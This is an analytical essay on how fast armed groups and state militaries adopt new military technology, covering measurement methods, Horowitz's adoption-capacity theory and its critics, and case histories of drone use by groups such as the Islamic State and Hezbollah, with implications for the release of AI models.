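# How fast armed groups and state militaries adopt new military technology, and what that implies for AI

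## What counts as adoption and how its speed is measured

Armed groups are organised non-state actors that use violence, including insurgents, militias, terrorist groups and cartels. They and state militaries now use much of the same technology. Brookings, a Washington think tank, expects non-state groups to adopt many of the tools that conventional armies and consumers already use, including drones and artificial intelligence (AI). How soon they do so, compared with the armies that fight them, affects how much warning a government gets and matters to companies deciding when to release a powerful AI model.

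A common view is that armed groups adopt new technology faster than state militaries. *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?*, a study of how such groups use consumer technology, describes them as "deadly early adopters". The usual explanation is that an army has to write a requirement, find the money, run trials, sign a contract and train its units, while a militia can order a drone online. An article from the US Army War College criticizes US procurement for rewarding accuracy and reliability while giving too little weight to how quickly a weapon can be produced and improved in the field.

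It is plausible that armed groups buy new technology faster than states because they need fewer approvals, but less plausible that they are also faster at everything that comes after. Hariri and Wingender (2025) point out in *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression*, a study of which states acquired which weapons since 1816, that militaries often re-equip very quickly once they decide to. Tsarist Russia adopted a new magazine rifle in 1891 and within five years had made two million, enough for every soldier. The Royal Navy began sheathing the hulls of its largest warships in copper in 1779 and had finished the entire fleet by 1786. In that year, only 3 per cent of the merchant ships on Lloyd's register had copper-sheathed hulls, although their owners did not need an admiralty's approval. Whether armed groups are faster therefore depends on which part of the process is measured.

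### Four dates

A technology's availability date is the first date an outsider could buy, download or copy it in usable form. First use is an actor's first documented operational use, successful or not. Effective use begins when the actor repeatedly gets the results it intended. Routine use begins when the technology is part of units, training and supply across the whole organisation.

First use and effective use need separate dates because early attempts often go badly. *Virtual Plotters* describes a curve in which groups that try a new consumer technology disproportionately underperform or fail at first, then do better, partly because companies keep improving the product. The date should also specify what the technology was used for. *Understanding Terrorist Innovation* (Dass, 2026) reports that the Islamic State began buying and flying drones in 2014, for reconnaissance and propaganda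 films, and moved to attacks by 2016, so its adoption date depends on whether all drones count or only armed ones.

Even first use is hard to date, because the date depends on whether a trial counts as use. For armed drones used by non-state groups, two sources give dates twelve years apart, though both may be right about the events. *Off the Shelf* (Chávez and Swed, 2020), a survey of drone use by 40 armed groups, traces the first known attempt to 1994, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo ran trials that failed. Haugstvedt (2024) starts in 2006, when the Lebanese group Hezbollah launched three armed drones.

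Under the definition above, adoption dates from 2006, since a trial is not an operation. That is also the only choice that treats states and armed groups alike. Hariri and Wingender do not count a state as using a weapon while it is only experimenting with prototypes, so a cult's failed trials should not count either. Plans are also excluded. Dass, following the terrorism scholar Paul Gill, holds that an idea becomes an innovation only when a group implements it. One example of an excluded plan, reported by Chávez and Swed, is the Jewish Defense League's 1973 discussion of bombing a Soviet diplomatic building with a "drone airplane".

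### The lag

The adoption lag is the time between availability and use:

L = t(use) − t(available)

Each actor has three lags for each technology: the time to first use, to effective use and to routine use. A single figure is not enough, as an invented example shows. Suppose a small drone goes on sale in 2020, and a militia and an army take it up as follows, with the lag in brackets.

| | First use | Effective use | Routine use |
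|---|---|---|---|
| Militia | 2021 (1 year) | 2023 (3 years) | 2029 (9 years) |
| Army | 2024 (4 years) | 2025 (5 years) | 2026 (6 years) |

The militia first uses drones three years before the army does, but its use becomes routine three years after the army's. A handful of enthusiasts can learn to fly a drone within months, but the skill stays with them, and the militia has to replace them when they die or leave. The army takes four years to approve the purchase, then issues the drone to every battalion. A journalist writing in 2022 would be right that militias out-innovate armies, and a historian writing in 2030 would be right that armies got there first, because the journalist is judging by first use and the historian by routine use.

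Economists who study civilian technology ran into the same difficulty. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *Technology Diffusion*, observe that a yes-or-no measure of adoption treats a company where one worker uses a machine the same as a company where everybody does. They describe the usage lag, the number of years since the United States last used a technology as intensively as a given country does now. In 1990 Uruguay produced as much electricity per person as the United States had in 1949, so its usage lag was 41 years, although electricity had reached Uruguay long before.

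How soon a technology arrives and how intensively it is used can also vary quite independently. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) estimates that the average lag before a technology reaches a country fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. Yet across the whole set of technologies, developing economies' intensity of use is still only 53 per cent of that in advanced economies. I don't think a short lag to first use, for a country or an insurgency, is good evidence of a short lag to routine use.

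### Available from when

The measured speed of adoption depends as much on the start date as on the end date. Fink and colleagues count from a technology's invention. Hariri and Wingender count from the first adoption by any state. France adopted recoilless artillery in 1898 and Germany in 1904, so by their measure Germany's lag was six years. For a product with a civilian market, the count could also start on the day it went on general sale.

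Drones show how far apart these starting points can be. *Military Drone Proliferation Marks Destabilizing Shift in Africa's Armed Conflicts* (Allen, 2025) reports that South African firms have made unmanned military systems since the 1970s. Small commercial drones were on sale by 2011, when Libyan rebels bought one from a Canadian company. If the Islamic State began flying drones in 2013, as Chávez and Swed say (Dass says 2014), its lag was around forty years from the start of military production and about two from the Libyan purchase.

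Commercial sale is the better starting point for testing the claim about procurement rules, because from then on a militia and an army could buy the same drone from the same shop. An army that flew military drones before commercial ones appeared would have a negative lag. Defining the technology narrowly, as the small off-the-shelf drone, and dating the army's first use of that avoids the problem.

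A technology can also become available to different actors at different times. Chávez and Swed note that mid-sized military drones reach armed groups only through a state sponsor, so the relevant date for Hezbollah is when Iran was willing to supply them. An AI capability can have several availability dates. A laboratory demonstrates it, may later sell access to it, and later still somebody may publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's control. If a group formed after the availability date, its measured delay should exclude the years before it existed.

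### Groups that never adopt

Most lag figures come from actors that adopted, because a lag can't be calculated without an adoption date. Some of the other actors will never adopt, while others will adopt after the data end, a problem statisticians call censoring. For example, Dass reports that Al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula first adopted drones in mid-2023, so any dataset that stops in 2019 would count it as a non-adopter.

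Leaving these actors out makes adoption look faster than it was, and the distortion is largest where the fewest actors adopt. Another invented example covers ten armed groups and ten armies over the five years after a drone goes on sale.

| Number adopting in | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Not by end of year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten armed groups | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
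| Ten armies | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

After five years, nine of the ten armies have the drone, but only four of the ten groups do. The average lag makes the groups look about twice as fast, at 1.75 years compared with 3.7 for the armies, because it counts only adopters.

A hazard rate corrects for this. It is the chance that an actor adopts in a given year, given that it has not adopted before:

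h = adoptions in the year ÷ actors that had not yet adopted when the year began

This calculation includes every actor for as long as it goes without the technology. The armed groups spent 37 group-years at risk of adopting (10 in the first year, then 8, 7, 6 and 6) and made four adoptions, a hazard of about 11 per cent a year. The armies made nine adoptions in 38 army-years, or about 24 per cent a year. If those rates held constant, the average wait would be the inverse of the hazard, a little over nine years for a group and a little over four for an army. By this measure the armies adopted faster, the reverse of the earlier result.

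The rates change from year to year, though, so the yearly figures are more informative than the average. The groups' hazard is 20 per cent in the first year and zero in the last two, which suggests that a few keen groups adopted at once and the rest may never adopt. The armies' hazard climbs from zero to 67 per cent. A forecaster who applied the 11 per cent average to the six remaining groups would probably overestimate how many will adopt.

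Armed groups are also destroyed much more often than states. If three of the six non-adopting groups collapse at the end of year two, they leave the count from then on, the total falls to 28 group-years, and the hazard rises to 14 per cent. Removing them is correct if collapse is unrelated to adoption. But if the weakest groups are both the most likely to collapse and the least likely to adopt, the corrected figure is too high. *Understanding and Reducing the Ability of Violent Nonstate Actors to Adapt*, a RAND study by Vasseur, Serena and colleagues, found that most adaptations by armed groups come in the first five years of a group's existence. A careful estimate would therefore let the hazard vary with a group's age as well as with the time since the technology appeared.

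Hariri and Wingender discuss two simpler remedies, which are to drop non-adopters or to assign them a lag of 50 years. Both can distort the result. Assigning 50 years to the six groups above gives an average lag of 31 years, nearly all of which comes from the assumed value. They calculate no average lag for armed drones because the technology is still in the early stages of spreading among states. That is sensible, but it means there is no ready-made state figure to compare with the one for armed groups.

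### Like with like

Much of the case for fast armed groups compares the quickest group with the average army. The Islamic State is the usual example, and it was exceptional. Some of the apparent difference in speed would arise simply because there are more armed groups than states. Chávez and Swed's later dataset covers 998 armed groups, against roughly 190 states. If all the groups existed at once, and every group and state had the same one-in-a-thousand chance of adopting a technology each year, the first group would adopt it after about a year and a half on average and the first state after nearly six years. A fair comparison would use the median group and the median army, or the same percentile of each.

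Another difference is that armed groups are fighting more or less by definition, while most armies are at peace most of the time. Hariri and Wingender find that states at war in the decade after a weapon's introduction adopted it about two and a half years sooner, after allowing for fixed differences between states and between weapons. This is a correlation, but it is large enough that armies at war are the better benchmark for armed groups.

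Secrecy can make recorded adoption dates too late, and publicity can make them too early. If an air force flies a new drone for six years before admitting it, a researcher working from public reports will date first use six years late. Hariri and Wingender's dates before 1950 rest in part on declassified intelligence about foreign arsenals, which became public long afterward. Armed groups more often advertise their weapons. Chávez and Swed count 18 military drones that the Islamic State seized in 2016, including an American Reaper, and report that the group did nothing with most such captures except boast about them on social media. A researcher who took the boasts at face value would mistake capture for adoption. Armed groups also have good reason to keep quiet about surveillance flights, so their adoption can be dated too late as well.

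### What the datasets can date

The fullest data on armed groups come from Kerry Chávez and Ori Swed at Texas Tech University. Their dataset covers 998 groups from 1995 to 2019. It includes groups that never used drones, which are needed to calculate a hazard, the rate at which groups that have not yet adopted drones do so. Chávez and Swed used the dataset to study which groups adopt drones and found that ties to other groups were the best predictor. *Violent Non-State Actors Usage of Drone Technology* (Swed 2019) describes the data as drawn from open sources. Such sources can date a group's adoption no earlier than its first publicly reported drone, and a group whose flights went unreported will look like a non-adopter.

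Conflict event records give exact dates but mainly cover violence. The largest set, from the monitoring organisation ACLED, puts strikes by aircraft and by drones in one category. ACLED (2026) explains that a drone strike during a ground battle is recorded as a battle, and that several strikes by the same actor on one place in one day count as a single event. Only the free-text notes show whether a drone was involved and of what type, and they do so inconsistently. Reconnaissance drones rarely appear unless someone shoots one down. The records can still date a first armed use, as when ACLED (2025) logged the Islamic State's Somali branch using drones for the first time in January 2025. They are much less useful for measuring how often a group flies drones, and therefore for measuring effective use.

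This matters in Africa, where armed groups flew drones mostly for reconnaissance and propaganda, according to the United Nations study *The Use of Uncrewed Aerial Systems by Non-State Armed Groups* (UNIDIR, 2024). UNIDIR reported in January 2024 that these groups had not used armed drones for strikes. Fifteen months later, Allen reported that militants in the Sahel had begun dropping explosives from drones during 2023 and 2024. First-use dates for recent years should therefore be treated as provisional.

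Uppsala University's conflict programme publishes an alternative to ACLED, described in *UCDP Drones in GED Codebook* (Pettersson 2022), that lists the operator and the earliest and latest possible dates for each drone event from 2001 to 2021. Unlike ACLED, it includes only events from conflicts or campaigns that killed at least 25 people in some year, so it can miss a small group's first experiments.

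Researchers use inventories to measure adoption by states. Hariri and Wingender record whether each country's forces used each of 29 weapons in each year, and the published version, *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026), covers 31. The adoption year is known exactly, or known to lie outside the period, for 95.5 per cent of state-weapon pairs. The entries are yes or no and don't cover quantities, training or doctrine, so they show when a weapon entered a country's forces but not whether it was used effectively or routinely. Allen's count of African drone purchases, which draws on an inventory by the Center for a New American Security, uses the dates of acquisition agreements. Crews for the Turkish TB2, the most popular combat drone on the continent, then need months of training, so the purchase date precedes first use by at least that long.

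A more serious problem is that the inventories and the armed-group data cover different equipment. Hariri and Wingender include only equipment explicitly designed to kill, while Chávez and Swed find that armed groups mostly fly hobby and commercial drones. A militia that scouts with a shop-bought quadcopter therefore counts as an adopter in the armed-group data, but an army that scouts with the same quadcopter does not count as one in the inventories until it acquires an armed drone.

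## Why cost, organisation and need set the pace

Armies are not always slow to adopt new technology and armed groups are not always quick, so procurement rules alone do not set the pace. Tsarist Russia gave its whole army a new rifle in five years, while most of the armed groups that could have taken up suicide bombing after the early 1980s never did, although the equipment cost very little. The political scientist Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, applied in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), is meant to cover both armies and armed groups. It holds that the spread of a new way of fighting depends on what it costs and how much an organisation must change to use it.

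### Two barriers

Financial intensity is the unit cost of a new capability and how far the spending serves only military purposes. Armies and militias can more easily acquire a technology that civilians also buy, because the civilian market pays for much of its development. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz 2018) contrasts railways with stealth technology. Railways let nineteenth-century armies move faster, but merchants wanted them too, so dense networks grew up around the world and no country kept a lasting advantage. Stealth has no civilian customers, is expensive and is hard to copy, so few states can imitate it.

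Organisational capital is an organisation's ability to change its routines, training and structure. Horowitz took the idea from studies of business, which found that large, established companies handle gradual improvements well but often fail when a new product demands different routines. Their expertise in the old method leads them to overlook the new one, and people whose careers depend on the old method obstruct the change. Horowitz judges organisational capital by how much an organisation spends on experiments and how broadly it defines its task. By his account, the US Army in Vietnam had come to see its task as applying overwhelming firepower, which made counterinsurgency harder to learn. He also treats youth as a sign of organisational capital, because older organisations have had more time to accumulate people who can veto a change.

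Aircraft carriers show how organisation can slow adoption. Britain's Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918, but it was the best in the world at fighting with battleships and saw carriers mainly as a way to launch aircraft that would spot for the battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a mobile airfield. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed.

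Each scale can be high or low, which gives four combinations. Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) pairs three of them with historical cases, which the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* describes.

| Cost | Organisational change | Prediction | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Few actors adopt, slowly, and the leader keeps its advantage for a long time | Aircraft carriers |
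| High | Low | Rich actors adopt and pull further ahead; spread quickens if the cost falls | Nuclear weapons |
| Low | High | Young, flexible actors adopt first; established ones can afford it but struggle to change | Suicide bombing |
| Low | Low | Most actors that want it adopt quickly, and going first brings little lasting advantage | None |

The book's other case, battleships, scores medium on both, but past investment still mattered. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the far more powerful dreadnought helped Germany gain on Britain because Germany had no large, outdated fleet to rebuild or abandon.

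The theory is easy to use in a circular way because, as a review in the Yale Review of International Studies points out, Horowitz never defines organisational capital tightly. A reader can conclude that a state had enough of it because it succeeded and too little because it failed. Horowitz knows this and wants to measure capacity from before the innovation appears, which is one reason he relies on an organisation's age. The reviewer doubts that measure too, since an organisation may have lasted because it was good at adapting.

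### The test on suicide bombing

Suicide bombing suits the theory because it is cheap but hard for an organisation to adopt. Horowitz cites an estimate of about $150 for the materials of one bomb. But a group has to change whom it recruits and how it trains them, persuade its members that the tactic is legitimate, and accept losing people who may be among its most skilled.

Al-Qaeda's first major attack shows that money was not enough for a group to adopt suicide bombing quickly. In the mid-1990s Osama bin Laden decided that the group, which had mostly financed and trained others, should carry out a large operation itself. It had funds, weapons and committed members. He still sent senior commanders to learn from Hezbollah, a Shia group whose theology he rejected and which had not carried out a suicide attack for years, and told them to study its 1983 bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut.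 Al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa in 1998. Horowitz takes this account from the 9/11 Commission. Al-Qaeda formed in 1988, so it took ten years to first use the tactic, even though other groups were using it throughout that time.

To test the theory more widely, Horowitz started with 823 groups in a terrorism database covering 1968 to 2006. He kept the 233 that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person, since many of the others were names that somebody had used once or invented. Of the 233, 41 had used suicide bombing. Robert Pape had explained the tactic as a response to foreign occupation, but he had studied only groups that used it. Horowitz improved on this by including the 192 groups that had not, and he found that groups with nationalist aims were not significantly more likely than others to adopt it.

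He measured a group's flexibility by its age, calculated as 2006 minus the year it formed. In his simplest model, the chance p that a group had used the tactic by 2006 follows

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = −0.407 − 0.066 × age

Each extra year of age lowers a group's odds of adopting the tactic by about 6 per cent. The formula gives a 40 per cent chance of adoption for a group formed in 2006, 15 per cent for one formed in 1986, and about 5 per cent for the Provisional IRA, which formed in 1969 and never adopted it. The effect of age shrank somewhat but stayed statistically significant when the model also included groups' motives, location in Lebanon, Israel or Iraq after the 2003 invasion, and links to al-Qaeda. In that fuller model, a strong link to al-Qaeda multiplied the odds of adoption by about six and a half.

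When Horowitz let the effect of age differ between religious and other groups, nearly all of it came from the religious ones. Their estimated chance of adopting was 50 to 60 per cent in the first five years and fell to 27 per cent by year fifteen and 15 per cent by year twenty-two. For non-religious groups it never exceeded 7.5 per cent, and its decline with age was not significant. This is awkward for the theory that age makes organisations rigid, which should apply to secular groups as well. Horowitz argues that religious networks spread the know-how, so most secular groups had no one to teach them and their flexibility made little difference.

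The secular Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka don't fit either pattern easily. They carried out 191 suicide attacks between 1981 and 2003, nearly as many as all the groups in the Middle East combined. Horowitz counts them as young because their insurgency began around 1982, but he also notes that some of their members were training abroad in the late 1970s. He dates the Provisional IRA from its foundation, and if he dated the Tigers the same way, they would be older than the tactic they adopted.

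### Age, size or need

The most detailed challenge came from Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, who reanalysed Horowitz's data in *The spread of military innovations* (2014) and concluded that it did not support his theory. Horowitz replied in January 2015, and Gilli and Gilli answered him point by point in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*.

Part of the dispute is over how Horowitz measures age. He counts every group's age up to 2006, whether or not the group still existed. Of two groups that each lasted a year, one formed in 1983 gets an age of 23 and one formed in 2005 gets an age of 1. His variable therefore records only when a group formed, and the regression shows only that groups formed later were more likely to use suicide bombing. Gilli and Gilli note that 18 of the 41 adopters formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Those groups may have been more flexible, or they may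 have formed in a war where the tactic was already common and wanted to use it from the start.

Horowitz replied that founding date is the right measure for his theory, which predicts that groups formed before the tactic's debut, around 1981, should adopt it less often than groups formed later. He also ran new tests that accounted for each group's last active year and excluded groups that had ended before 1987. Gilli and Gilli welcomed the tests but said that they could not separate the effect of a group's flexibility from that of its exposure to the tactic. A group active from 1977 to 1987 saw very few suicide attacks, whereas one active from 1987 to 1997 could watch the campaigns of the Tamil Tigers and Hamas. Horowitz's control for Iraq removes some of the effect of the post-2001 wars, but not their effect in other countries.

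Gilli and Gilli also argued that size is a better measure than age, because business research on disruptive innovation stresses the difficulties large companies face. They sorted groups into four bands, from under a hundred members to over ten thousand. Size had no significant effect in some versions of their analysis. In others, larger groups were more likely to adopt, the opposite of what they took the theory to predict. Horowitz objected that size was never part of his argument and that a band running from 100 to 1,000 members combines very different groups. Gilli and Gilli pointed to a footnote in his own article, which said that size might reduce adoption but that the data to test this were lacking. When Horowitz added size to his own analysis, the results were similarly mixed. A positive effect would be hard to interpret, since larger groups carry out more attacks and so have more chances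 to be recorded as users.

Their strongest point concerns need. Horowitz assumes that groups fighting for survival all have reason to consider a promising tactic, and he reads a failure to adopt mainly as a lack of capacity. But the share of groups that adopt is the share that want to, multiplied by the share of those that can:

share adopting = share willing × share of the willing that are able

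Horowitz found that 41 of 233 groups, just under 18 per cent, adopted suicide bombing. That rate alone doesn't show whether groups mostly lacked the interest or the ability. Adoption would be 18 per cent if 90 per cent of groups wanted the tactic and a fifth of those could manage it, or if 30 per cent wanted it and three-fifths of those could manage it.

To measure need, Gilli and Gilli used the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the army each group was fighting. They reasoned that ordinary attacks fail against a well-protected enemy, so groups have an incentive to try something else. Groups that faced more mechanised armies were more likely to adopt suicide attacks, even after allowing for the enemy country's wealth and type of government. Once Gilli and Gilli included this measure, Horowitz's variable lost statistical significance in seven of their nine models. They also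 found that 64.5 per cent of suicide attacks hit military or police targets and 12.2 per cent hit political ones, both usually well guarded.

Horowitz objected that armoured vehicles have little to do with the police stations and bases that bombers usually hit. Gilli and Gilli conceded that the measure is imperfect but thought it unlikely that a state would protect its patrols and neglect its bases. Horowitz also noted that their figures stop in 2001, before the most active decade of suicide bombing. Gilli and Gilli replied that later figures would be misleading, because some states bought more equipment in response to the attacks, and that they had repeated the test with mechanisation figures from 1981, before the campaigns began.

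Neither age nor mechanisation is a satisfactory explanation. Age, as Horowitz measured it, can't be separated from when a group was founded. Mechanisation describes the enemy, so it cannot explain why two groups facing the same army behaved differently. Hamas and Fatah both fought Israel, but Hamas was carrying out suicide bombings on Israeli buses in the 1990s, while Fatah, the older group, adopted suicide bombing only during the second Palestinian uprising, which began in 2000. Horowitz plausibly attributes the gap to Fatah's long experience with other methods and to the number of people inside it who could block a change. Politics may also explain it, as it may for the Provisional IRA. Stathis Kalyvas and Ignacio Sánchez-Cuenca, whose argument Horowitz discusses, think the Provisional IRA feared losing public support if bombers killed civilians. Horowitz stresses that it counted the safety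 of its own volunteers among its criteria for a successful operation.

The finding about ties between groups has held up better. Gilli and Gilli did not dispute it, and *Twenty-first Century Diffusion Patterns*, a thesis at Tufts University, likewise found that suicide bombing spread between 1981 and 2000 among groups that shared a social network. Chávez and Swed later found that ties to other groups best predict drone adoption. But when CNAS, in its *Special Abu Muqawama Q&A* (2010), asked Horowitz why several groups in contact with Hezbollah had largely not copied it, he said that contact made adoption significantly more likely but did not determine it. Some of the apparent effect may also be reverse causation, because a group that has already decided to adopt will look for a teacher.

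A better test would compare hazard rates of adoption among groups active at the same time, using each group's age and size in each year, to see whether older groups were slower than younger ones with the same examples to copy. Gilli and Gilli say good data on age and size are lacking. Until somebody runs this test with such data, organisational rigidity can reasonably explain particular cases but is a weak basis for forecasting which armed groups will adopt.

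### Open and closed technology

Horowitz's theory takes an innovation's price as given, while Audrey Kurth Cronin, a scholar of terrorism at American University, asks who controls the technology. Her *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age* separates closed periods of technological change from open ones. In the closed period that covered most of the twentieth century, scientific and military elites could limit access to major inventions such as radar and nuclear weapons, which needed large investments and stayed secret. In an open period, inventions spread through ordinary commerce, and tinkerers and hobbyists improve them. She places one open period in the late nineteenth century and another after about 1993, when the United States began sharing government-funded technologies, including the forerunner of the internet.

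Dynamite is Cronin's main evidence from the earlier period. Alfred Nobel patented it in 1867 for engineering work, and the Russian group People's Will used it to kill Tsar Alexander II in 1881, so armed groups had it within fourteen years. *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (Hammes 2020), a review of Cronin's book *Power to the People*, reports that she collected data on 1,291 bombings and found that the vast majority took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. The pattern fits her argument that terrorism followed the spread of production. But factories tend to stand near railways, mines and large cities, where anarchists and their targets also were. Showing that supply drove the bombings would require evidence that comparable cities far from a factory had fewer of them.

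The contrast between Europe and the United States is more persuasive. European governments regulated dynamite in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and the number of bombings fell. The United States did not regulate it, and Cronin counts 216 bombings there by anarchists and unionists between 1867 and 1934. Hammes writes that the American attacks continued until the country dealt with the social grievances behind them, so both access to dynamite and motive seem to have mattered.

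Cronin's other historical case, the AK-47, fits her categories less neatly. The rifle was a Soviet military weapon and, unlike dynamite, had no civilian purpose. It reached armed groups because factories in the Warsaw Pact countries, Egypt and China made it in huge numbers, and tens of thousands leaked into legal and illegal markets. It was light, simple and very reliable, and it let small units at least match government troops at close range, which mattered more because the insurgents usually chose when to fight. A weapon can therefore start as a closed technology and become open when enough suppliers make it, even if no state intends armed groups to have it.

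Cronin concludes from these cases that armed groups favour weapons that are accessible, cheap, simple to use, easy to carry and hide, and effective. They also favour technologies that work in many settings, become more effective when combined with others, have symbolic value, and can be used in unexpected ways. In Horowitz's terms, accessibility and a low price mean low financial intensity, and simplicity means little organisational change. Effectiveness and symbolic value concern what a group wants, which his theory mostly leaves out.

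The list is a sensible checklist for spotting dangerous technologies, but as a theory it shares the weakness that Horowitz found in Pape, because it comes from technologies that armed groups did adopt. Armed groups must have passed over many cheap, simple and portable products, and nobody has counted those. Cronin remarks that insurgents have historically adapted widely used technology and have not sought out the most advanced. This is more useful for timing adoption, because it suggests counting from the date when a product became common, which may be years after its invention.

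### Cheap products and costly systems

For a cheap, general-purpose commercial technology, the three approaches lead to much the same forecast. Almost every group can afford it, so first use should come soon after it goes on general sale. The first armed groups to adopt it should be those in contact with a group that already uses it and those whose usual methods are failing against a stronger enemy. Younger groups may also adopt it sooner, though the evidence for that is weaker. Many other groups will not adopt it, just as most of the 233 groups never took up suicide bombing. The record of drone use by armed groups is a direct test of this forecast.

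Militaries are likely to adopt a technology quickly when it improves a job they already do and slowly when it threatens high-status groups. Horowitz gives a US example of each. Software that sorts drone video does not disrupt any high-status specialty, whereas the Air Force, which fighter pilots dominate, has been hesitant about uncrewed aircraft. Delays caused by such resistance would persist even if procurement were instant.

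The theory predicts much less about routine use. According to the Yale Review of International Studies, the theory ignores quantity, so the Swiss Guard and the Chinese army both count as having rifles. An army's larger budget and permanent training system should help it spread a new tool through the whole force, but that expectation does not come from Horowitz's tests.

The forecast reverses when a technology is costly to integrate. Combining sensors, communications, weapons and trained people into a working system takes both money and reorganisation. Aircraft carriers are the precedent. China's navy had been working on carrier operations for two decades when Horowitz wrote in 2018 that it was only starting to become competent. Armed groups will probably learn to use such systems effectively late or not at all, unless a state supplies the equipment and trains the operators. AI for complex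 weapon systems would fall into this category.

Cronin disagrees with this half of the forecast. She argues that integrating complex systems once took a national army, but that digital technology now lets individuals and small groups do it. Which view applies depends on who does the integrating. Buyers avoid the organisational work when a manufacturer has already combined a camera, radio, navigation and software in one product, but they still have to do it when the parts come from different makers and must function together under fire.

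Horowitz notes that training an advanced AI algorithm takes a great deal of computing hardware, while running it takes far less, and software is easy to copy. The developer therefore bears most of the expense, and an armed group can cheaply use a model it could not afford to build. In a later essay, *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz expects military uses that draw on commercial algorithms, such as image recognition, to spread relatively quickly. He expects algorithms that help commanders manage a whole battle to spread more slowly, because they have few civilian equivalents and militaries will probably develop them in secret.

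## How armed groups adopted commercial drones

Consumer drones are a good test of Horowitz's forecast that some armed groups will adopt a cheap product quickly and many others never will. The drones became cheap and easy to fly within a few years, and researchers have recorded many of the groups that flew them.

### An improving product

In *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?*, Daveed Gartenstein-Ross, Matt Shear and David Jones attribute much of the speed of adoption to manufacturers and divide the process into four stages. During early adoption, a group tries a new consumer technology and mostly fails. During iteration, companies improve the product for ordinary customers, and the group gets the improvements without paying to develop them. At breakthrough, the group's success rate rises sharply. During competition, governments and companies respond with countermeasures, and either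 side may gain the advantage.

They compare the early stages to software firms releasing a rough first version and improving it once customers are using it. By that logic, a crashed drone is part of how a group learns, and an analyst who dismisses it as a failure may miss what comes next. They also caution that not every group follows this sequence. Some never get past failure, and others begin with a spectacular success and then fail to match it.

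By one account, armed groups' early adoption of drones ran from 1994 to 2005. Aum Shinrikyo had as much as $1.5 billion, along with physicists and chemists from Japan's best universities, but its remote-controlled helicopter crashed in trials. In 2002, American supporters of Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group based in Pakistan, bought control equipment that the seller rated for five miles, but it lost its signal after 200 metres.

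During the iteration stage, from 2005 to 2014, the drones available to buyers without a state sponsor were still expensive and hard to fly, with short range and small payloads. The drones that Libyan rebels got from a Canadian manufacturer in 2011 cost an estimated $100,000 to $150,000 each. That same year, the FBI arrested Rezwan Ferdaus, a physics graduate who planned to attack the Pentagon with model aircraft. The aircraft he obtained could carry about an eighth of the weight he had expected.

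In January 2013 the Chinese manufacturer DJI released the Phantom, a small four-rotor drone that cost less than $2,000 and came already tuned, so buyers could fly it straight from the box. Worldwide sales of commercial drones rose from 128,000 in 2013 to 1.14 million in 2015. Chávez and Swed, in *Violent Nonstate Exploitation of Commercial Drones*, also place the turning point in armed groups' use of drones around 2013. Before then only the more capable groups had managed to use them, and afterwards a broad range of groups did.

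The Islamic State's purchases are the best evidence that armed groups relied on improvements in civilian drones. In 2014 a procurement network run by two of its supporters mainly ordered components for home-built aircraft. In 2015 the network switched to complete commercial drones, even though the Islamic State had its own workshops and engineers.

The four stages fit the history of the technology better than the history of any one group. Aum Shinrikyo and Lashkar-e-Taiba's American buyers failed in the first stage, and the Islamic State broke through in the third. The Islamic State's only known earlier attempt was an alleged plot involving remote-controlled helicopters, which the Iraqi government said it had stopped in June 2013. Manufacturers did most of the learning in between. A group with no history of failed attempts may therefore be about as close to success as one that has been trying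 for a decade.

### Hezbollah, Hamas and the Islamic State

Hezbollah first encountered drones as a target, when an Israeli drone guided the 1992 airstrike that killed its leader, Abbas al-Musawi. By 1997 the group was reportedly intercepting unsecured video from Israeli drones over southern Lebanon, and that September it used the footage to ambush an Israeli naval commando unit, killing 12 soldiers.

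Hezbollah's first publicised drone flight was in November 2004, when an Iranian-made aircraft flew over towns in northern Israel. A few months later another flew about 18 miles into Israeli airspace and returned to Lebanon. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues call the flights a partial success because they gave Hezbollah little beyond a psychological edge. Israel intercepted the drones Hezbollah sent during the 2006 war, at least one of which carried explosives. In 2012 the group flew a drone 35 miles into Israel, apparently to observe airfields and missile sites. Chávez and Swed describe the pace of Hezbollah's drone adoption as slow and steady, even with Iran supplying and funding the group.

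Hamas took longer to fly a drone. In January 2003 an Israeli newspaper reported that its members had spent months discussing model-aircraft bombs on online forums. Israel struck suspected drone facilities in 2012, and Palestinian security forces broke up a plot in the West Bank in 2013. Hamas launched at least two drones into Israeli airspace during the summer 2014 war, and Israel shot both down. The drones seem to have followed an Iranian military design, so the consumer market contributed little to these flights.

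The Islamic State, which had no state supplier, released propaganda films in the spring and summer of 2014 with aerial shots of suicide car bombings. In August it published drone footage of Tabqa air base in Syria before capturing the base. It ran its drones bureaucratically, under a committee for military manufacturing, and required operators to complete a checklist before each flight and record the mission afterwards. Dass adds that holding territory gave the group somewhere to experiment, often with little opposition.

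The group found it harder to use drones as weapons. In its first attempts, the explosives either failed to go off or went off long after soldiers had captured the drone. In October 2016, one exploded after Kurdish fighters shot it down, killing two of them and injuring two French soldiers. In January 2017, the group began dropping bombs from drones over Mosul, the Iraqi city where it was under siege, and many similar attacks followed.

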